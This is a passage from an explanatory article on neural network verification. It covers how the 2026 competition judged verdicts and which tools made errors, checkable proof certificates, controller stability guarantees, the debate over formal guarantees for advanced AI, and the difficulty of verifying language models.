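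### How the 2026 competition judged verdicts

For most problems, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. That run also has rounding error, so they need a rule for close cases.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a property requires an output above 0 and the true minimum is 0.00005. A proof of the property is then correct, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that produces 0.00005 also counts as a counterexample.

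In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers computed the output with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid, and a tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools. In the example, both tools would keep their points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on the reference software, although the results are now reproducible.

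The table lists every tool with at least one recorded error in the main track, which had 3,373 problems. The last column counts both false proofs and answers of "violated" without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | "Holds" verdicts counted | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 |
| CORA | 878 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 |
| ACT | 799 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 |
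| nnenum | 683 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The bug invalidated correct answers but did not cause Agate to verify false properties. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

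A tool can have a low error count even if its verdicts are unsound, as SobolBox shows. It samples and optimises a network's outputs, and reports "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. The competition nevertheless counted 204 of them and recorded only two errors of any kind, because a false "holds" verdict goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. A user therefore needs to know which method produced a verdict, as well as which tool.

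### Proofs that another program can check

Users can already check a counterexample. A verifier can make a "holds" verdict checkable too by writing out a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users then have to trust only the checker.

The proof contains the search tree and a certificate for each closed leaf. A common type of certificate, based on Farkas' lemma, assigns a non-negative multiplier to each linear inequality. If the multiplied inequalities add up to an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ -0.5, no point satisfies them all.

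In the two-neuron example, a counterexample would need h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The search closed three cases. Where the first unit is off, h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2. Adding these to -h1 - h2 ≤ -2.5 gives 0 ≤ -0.5, so each multiplier is 1. The case with only the second unit off works in the same way. Where both units are on, the certificate uses

- h1 - x1 - x2 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1,
- h2 - x1 + x2 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1,
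- x1 ≤ 1, with multiplier 2,
- -h1 - h2 ≤ -2.5, with multiplier 1.

All the variables cancel, and the sum is again 0 ≤ -0.5. The checker confirms that the three cases cover both states of every split neuron and that the arithmetic in each certificate is correct.

The checker must also confirm the neuron bounds, such as h2 ≤ 2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and -x2 ≤ 1 proves that z2 = x1 - x2 is at most 2, so h2 = ReLU(z2) is also at most 2. Gokavarapu's certificates for both kinds of step use fractions instead of floating-point numbers, so the checker can do the additions without rounding. The verifier may still use floating-point arithmetic to find the multipliers, because an incorrect certificate fails the check.

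Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Their checker walks through the tree and adds up linear combinations without division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding has led Marabou to close a leaf wrongly, the check fails at that leaf and the user gets a warning. On the ACAS Xu networks, they produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time.

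The main difficulty is that proofs can be very large. Although a counterexample is always short, a proof that none exists may need a certificate for every leaf of an enormous tree. Isac and colleagues note that if all such proofs could be kept to polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely. Marabou also records some intermediate results that turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes algorithms that remove them, the best of which reduced proof size by 37 to 82% on average and checking time by 30 to 88%.

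Proof production can also slow the verifier down, because the proofs take up memory and the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format cannot express (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*). One such optimisation replaces the network with a smaller one that covers all its behaviours. Elboher and colleagues are developing proofs that support this optimisation and could be much shorter, because most of the reasoning concerns the smaller network.

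The checker can also contain bugs. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written and proved correct in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The proof includes the mathematics behind Farkas' lemma.

GPU verifiers already compute most of what a certificate needs. A verifier could save the slopes α and multipliers β for each closed leaf, and a checker could repeat one backward pass per leaf with directed rounding. But a search with 200,000 subproblems has about 100,000 leaves, so storing 3,000 single-precision slopes per leaf would require 1.2 gigabytes, not counting any proof of the neuron bounds.

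A shorter proof could record only the splits and leave the checker to bound each leaf again. This saves storage but makes the checker slower and more complicated. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT, addresses both tasks. The competition does not yet require proofs of "holds" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

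### From a proven property to a safe system

A checked proof removes doubt about the stated property, but that property may be weak evidence of safety. Robustness only requires the classification to stay the same within a small set of inputs, so a network that gives every image the same class is perfectly robust even though it is useless as a classifier.

The usual input set is also a poor model of real variation. A box around a photograph contains images with independent noise in every pixel, which a camera rarely produces. It leaves out most images of the same object from a different angle, because even a small movement can change some pixels greatly. Guarantees for physical perturbations can also be very limited. The MetaRoom benchmark covers indoor scenes under camera movements, and its examples of the permitted movement are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

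Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate distorted digits. The verifier checks every image that the generator can produce from a small range of settings. These images are more realistic than those in a pixel box, but the guarantee covers only the real distortions that the generator reproduces.

Most robustness proofs also cover only inputs close to one particular input. A certified accuracy of 60% is statistical evidence about similar new images, but it doesn't prove anything about any one of them. The user could run the verifier on a new image, but without knowing the correct class, they could prove only that the network classifies nearby images the same way, and that classification may be wrong.

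### Controllers and whole state spaces

Guarantees can be broader for a controller with few inputs, because a verifier can cover every state in which the system is meant to operate. The property then describes how the controller and the physical system behave together.

Akinwande and colleagues compute the next state of such a system as

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ,

where x is the state, u(x) is the network's command, F describes how the system moves by itself, B describes the effect of the command, e is a disturbance within known limits, and δ is the length of a time step. Their method, CLIPPER, checks that every path from the initial states reaches a goal set and that none enters an unsafe set. The proof covers a fixed number of steps. It also says nothing about the time between steps unless the model accounts for it.

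A guarantee without a time limit needs a different property, called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if one step from any state in the set always ends in the set. If the set contains only safe states, a system that starts in it stays safe however long it runs. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests whether verifiers can prove this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. A verifier only has to examine one step, but for every state within the stated limits.

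A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step by enough that it cannot level off above zero, the system approaches the target. For example, suppose a one-dimensional model is next x = x + u and the controller outputs u = -x/2. Each step halves x, so V(x) = |x| proves stability.

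The proof depends on the model. If the motor is really five times as strong as modeled, the next state is x - 5x/2 = -1.5x, so the error grows by half at every step and the real system is unstable, even though the mathematics is still correct.

An engineer can allow for smaller errors by adding a disturbance to the model. If the next x is x/2 + e, with e between -0.1 and 0.1, then |x| falls whenever it is above 0.2, and the range from -0.2 to 0.2 is forward invariant. The guarantee is slightly weaker because the system may never settle at 0, but it covers every real system whose errors stay within the limits.

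The competition's Lyapunov benchmark, which tests a controller for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, illustrates this dependence. To avoid trigonometric functions, the benchmark's developers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. Ladner and colleagues describe the task as checking stability on random ring-shaped regions where the Lyapunov function V lies between two values. A proof applies to the approximating network. Extending it to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation error, and extending it to a real drone would require evidence about the drone.

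### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to much more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing is too weak for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. They propose three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model.

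In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be only as good as the model of that world, and that no adequate model exists for most threats of interest. Proving that a molecule will not harm people, for instance, would require a reliable model of the human body. He also argues that nobody could measure the starting conditions of such a system completely enough for a proof to apply.

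Supporters accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters argue that the model does not have to describe the world perfectly, and that it can include uncertainty, focus on one area of use, and support an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

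The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can allow for enough uncertainty to include the real system and still permit a useful proof. The one-dimensional controller is guaranteed to keep the state within 0.2 of the target if disturbances are at most 0.1, but only within 10 if they can reach 5. Engineers can often measure the relevant errors for a motor or an aircraft, but nobody has a comparable way to bound the errors in a model of how people would respond to an AI system's advice. The evidence from neural network verification supports the proposal for well-understood physical systems with few variables, but gives little reason to expect proofs about open-ended effects on society.

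Verification can avoid part of the scaling problem because a proof does not always have to cover the large model itself. An AI system could design a small controller and prove it safe, and a simple checker could examine both the controller and the proof before anyone uses the controller. Nobody would need to analyse billions of weights, but the specification and the model of the world would still have to be right.

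### Language models

Direct verification of a language model is difficult even with a precise property, partly because small edits to a text combine into a very large set of inputs. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible substitutes or spellings, the sentence has almost ten million versions. Text is made of discrete words or word fragments, but verifiers usually work with continuous ranges, so they enclose the numerical representations of these versions in a box, which also contains many points that no text produces.

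The competition's safeNLP benchmark takes this approach with two small classifiers. One detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other identifies medical questions. For each sentence, the developers generated variants with changed letters, words or phrasing. Sentence-BERT, a language model, converted the variants into vectors, which the developers represented with 30 numbers each. The verifier must prove that the network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box around these vectors.

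The verified network has only 128 hidden units, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT. If a user phrases the question in a new way, its vector may lie outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. The developers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language models. Such a filter could reliably recognise inputs within the proven regions, but it would not constrain what the larger model writes.

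Attention layers are also difficult to verify because a verifier has to relax their many products and softmax functions. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their developers also replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. Large language models have billions of parameters and generate text one piece at a time, feeding each piece back as input. A property of a whole answer therefore involves many linked copies of the network, much like a property of a controller over many time steps.

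*ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026), also from the NeuralSAT group, works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models, meaning a family of shapes that can enclose all the values a layer may produce. Better shapes could tighten the bounds, but the verifier would still need a specification to check. "The answer contains no dangerous advice" is not a linear condition on the output scores, and nobody has yet expressed it as a margin that a verifier could minimise.
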